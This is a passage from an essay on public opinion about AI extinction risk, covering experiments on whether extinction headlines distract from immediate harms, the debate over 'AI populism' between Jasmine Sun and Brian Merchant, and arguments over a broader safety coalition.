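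Not everyone on LessWrong thinks the public has been persuaded. *Our current big stupid* criticizes safety advocates for having no plan ready when people turned out to be somewhat receptive to regulation. It describes a hypothetical moment when 40% of people realize that AI could take over, perhaps because another 1% of the population is losing work every month. But losing a job may convince people that they need an income without convincing them that AI is about to take over.

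### Whether fear of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later, the *Washington Post* described how elite universities such as Stanford had become fixated on the idea. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people assess extreme risks, quotes both as examples of critics who want to set the subject aside.

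According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords similarly warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, although it did not rule out a catastrophe. The article adds that treating extinction as the most important risk suits wealthy groups in rich countries and overlooks people elsewhere who are already suffering.

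These critics make one claim about who fears extinction and another about what effect the fear has. If they mean that only an elite is afraid, the polls contradict them, since most Americans express concern about human survival when asked. But a small group may still have put the subject on the agenda and may give it far more weight than the public does.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms depends on several steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers separately. In one version, the talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. Neither step is certain. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and companies that attract more investment don't necessarily give less attention to present harms, because such harms can damage their brands.

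Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested whether headlines about extinction distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. Each number in the table is the rating that participants who read these headlines gave to immediate harms, minus the rating from participants who read nothing. A negative number means that the headlines made immediate harms seem less serious.

| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
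|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After the researchers corrected for testing 69 hypotheses, only the +0.18 effect was clearly more than chance. People who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction.

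The 0.42-point drop is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (the corrected p-value was 0.051, and the usual threshold is 0.05). A larger experiment in June found no such drop. Its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible. Half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so there may also be a real difference between the countries.

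Extinction headlines therefore don't seem to make people much less worried about immediate harms, at least right after reading them. But many critics worry more about the effect on legislators, funders and regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show how the headlines affect funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose which danger to address, whereas a survey respondent can rate them all highly.

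Some people have claimed more than the experiments show. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the distraction claim "simply is not true" and quotes Hoes's announcement that existential risks "do not distract from immediate harms". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

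Other evidence suggests that people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychology research, asked people about 16 concerns and found one dominant factor in the answers, so a person who worried about job losses tended to worry about plagiarism too. Some of this pattern may come from people who habitually choose high numbers for every question. People do distinguish between kinds of risk, however, since existential and immediate risks formed separate factors in Hoes and Gilardi's data.

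The University College London team has used its survey of AI researchers in the same debate. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers that "our survey suggests not" and calls the results a corrective to media hype, because only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry. By that test, researchers aren't concerned about most other harms either, including bias (4.5% of answers), inequality (3.8%), energy and resource use (1.4%) and environmental damage (1.3%). The team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, so nearly every category was bound to be small.

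Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure is incomplete, but the survey is still decent evidence that AI researchers as a group are not fixated on extinction. That also weakens the critics' description of existential risk as an elite fixation, unless the elite is a much smaller group than AI researchers. The survey included only researchers, so it didn't measure what the public thinks.

### AI populism

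In April 2026, Jasmine Sun defined AI populism on jasmi.news as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on an unwilling public so that they can lay off workers and watch the population. They don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful or self-driving taxis are safer. The term spread quickly. According to *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026), David Wallace-Wells announced in the *New York Times* the next month that AI populism had arrived.

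Sun's evidence included two attacks on Sam Altman's home within days, the gunfire at an Indiana councilman's house, local fights over data centers, artists' campaigns against colleagues who use AI, and AI's growing prominence as an issue. She also drew on two trips to Washington to meet labor advocates, social conservatives, environmentalists and defenders of states' rights who opposed AI, which she describes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026). Such campaigners may speak for many people, but unlike most of the public, they have jobs that require a worked-out position.

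The attacks are also weak evidence, because Sun's label covers people who had different reasons. The man accused of the Molotov cocktail attack had posted in the online chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI and condemned the violence. Transformer reports that people outside the AI world then celebrated the attack on Reddit and Instagram. If the accusation is true, someone who feared extinction committed the attack and people who resented billionaires cheered.

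The journalist Brian Merchant replied to Sun in *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism* (2026). *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026) quotes a passage in which Merchant doubts that most people are forming a new worldview about AI. He argues that they see it as an extension of an economy that was already unfair, so "AI populism" is just populism. The essay quoting him goes further, arguing that people are responding to how elites have treated them since about 1980. On this account, workers have little reason to trust a promise that everyone will share the gains from AI, because wealth became more concentrated, unions weakened and work became less secure. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), Nathaniel Persily similarly says that the last 20 years of technology have made many Americans doubt they will be among the winners.

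Sun and Merchant agree more than the argument over the label suggests. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sun says that AI populists see AI as part of an older problem, the concentration of control in a few corporations. Sun and Merchant still disagree about whether AI itself has become what people want to resist.

Poll results mostly support Merchant's view on that question. About half of American adults use chatbots, and most would accept AI in healthcare if a person checked its work. AI populists, in Sun's sense, would object even with that check. Widespread distrust of AI companies is consistent with both Merchant's account and Sun's.

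But Merchant also generalizes from particular groups. According to *A Seat on the Rocket Ship*, the essay opens with students booing at a graduation ceremony. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) draws on Merchant's interviews with hundreds of workers whose jobs AI had disrupted. New graduates and disrupted workers have more reason than most people to be angry about the economy.

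The theory that people are responding to elites also fits poorly with evidence from other countries. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* treats the backlash as a problem of the English-speaking world, and argues that Chinese people are cheerful about AI because their leaders have raised living standards. But Italians were as concerned as Americans in Pew's international survey. Sun, who asked people in China about AI for two weeks, found more resignation than trust. Protest is dangerous there and jobs are scarce, so people feel they have no choice but to adopt AI.

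A survey could separate dislike of AI from dislike of the people who run it. Researchers would describe the same AI system to all respondents, but tell half that a technology company owned it and half that a public body owned it and would share the profits. If the objections mostly disappeared in the second group, people would be objecting to the owners.

### The case for a broader coalition

Transformer's essay argues that safety advocates should work with the people Sun and Merchant describe. For years, the AI safety community tried to persuade executives and officials in private, partly because it feared that public attention would set off a race to build superintelligence. The essay says this left lobbyists and populist politicians to address everyone else. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts about their community's mistakes, the main complaints were that it was too insular and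 its arguments too theoretical. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office drew a couple of hundred people at most.

The essay proposes an alliance with people who worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centers. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that people feel these problems now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

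Leicht objects that a movement taking up every cause would eventually drop existential risk, and that the demands that rally a crowd, such as a ban on new data centers, often make poor policy. If it campaigned badly, the safety community could also lose its reputation for expertise and the public's existing vague support for regulation. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever groups have organized will shape the law. McCoy also argues that existential risk already ranks last among the public's concerns, so it may need allies to be considered at all. Existential risk did come last in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, but Leicht is concerned with support for regulation, which is high but could fall after a clumsy campaign.

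Participants in Engagious's focus groups backed the safety policies without fearing a catastrophe. This supports the essay on one point, that allies can want the same law for different reasons.

But Transformer also presents extinction as the endpoint of what people already fear, with humanity's loss of control as a natural extension of the concentration of power. This relies on the ambiguity that the LessWrong commenter noticed. Someone who mainly wants to take AI away from billionaires might be content with a publicly owned superintelligence, which someone who fears extinction would find just as dangerous as a private one.

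The volunteer who canvassed for Bores argued that a complete halt to AI development would now cause a recession and would divide such an alliance between people who had joined to protect jobs and people who had joined to prevent extinction. Polls with separate questions about jobs and extinction can find majorities worried about both, but they can't show which side those people would take on a halt.
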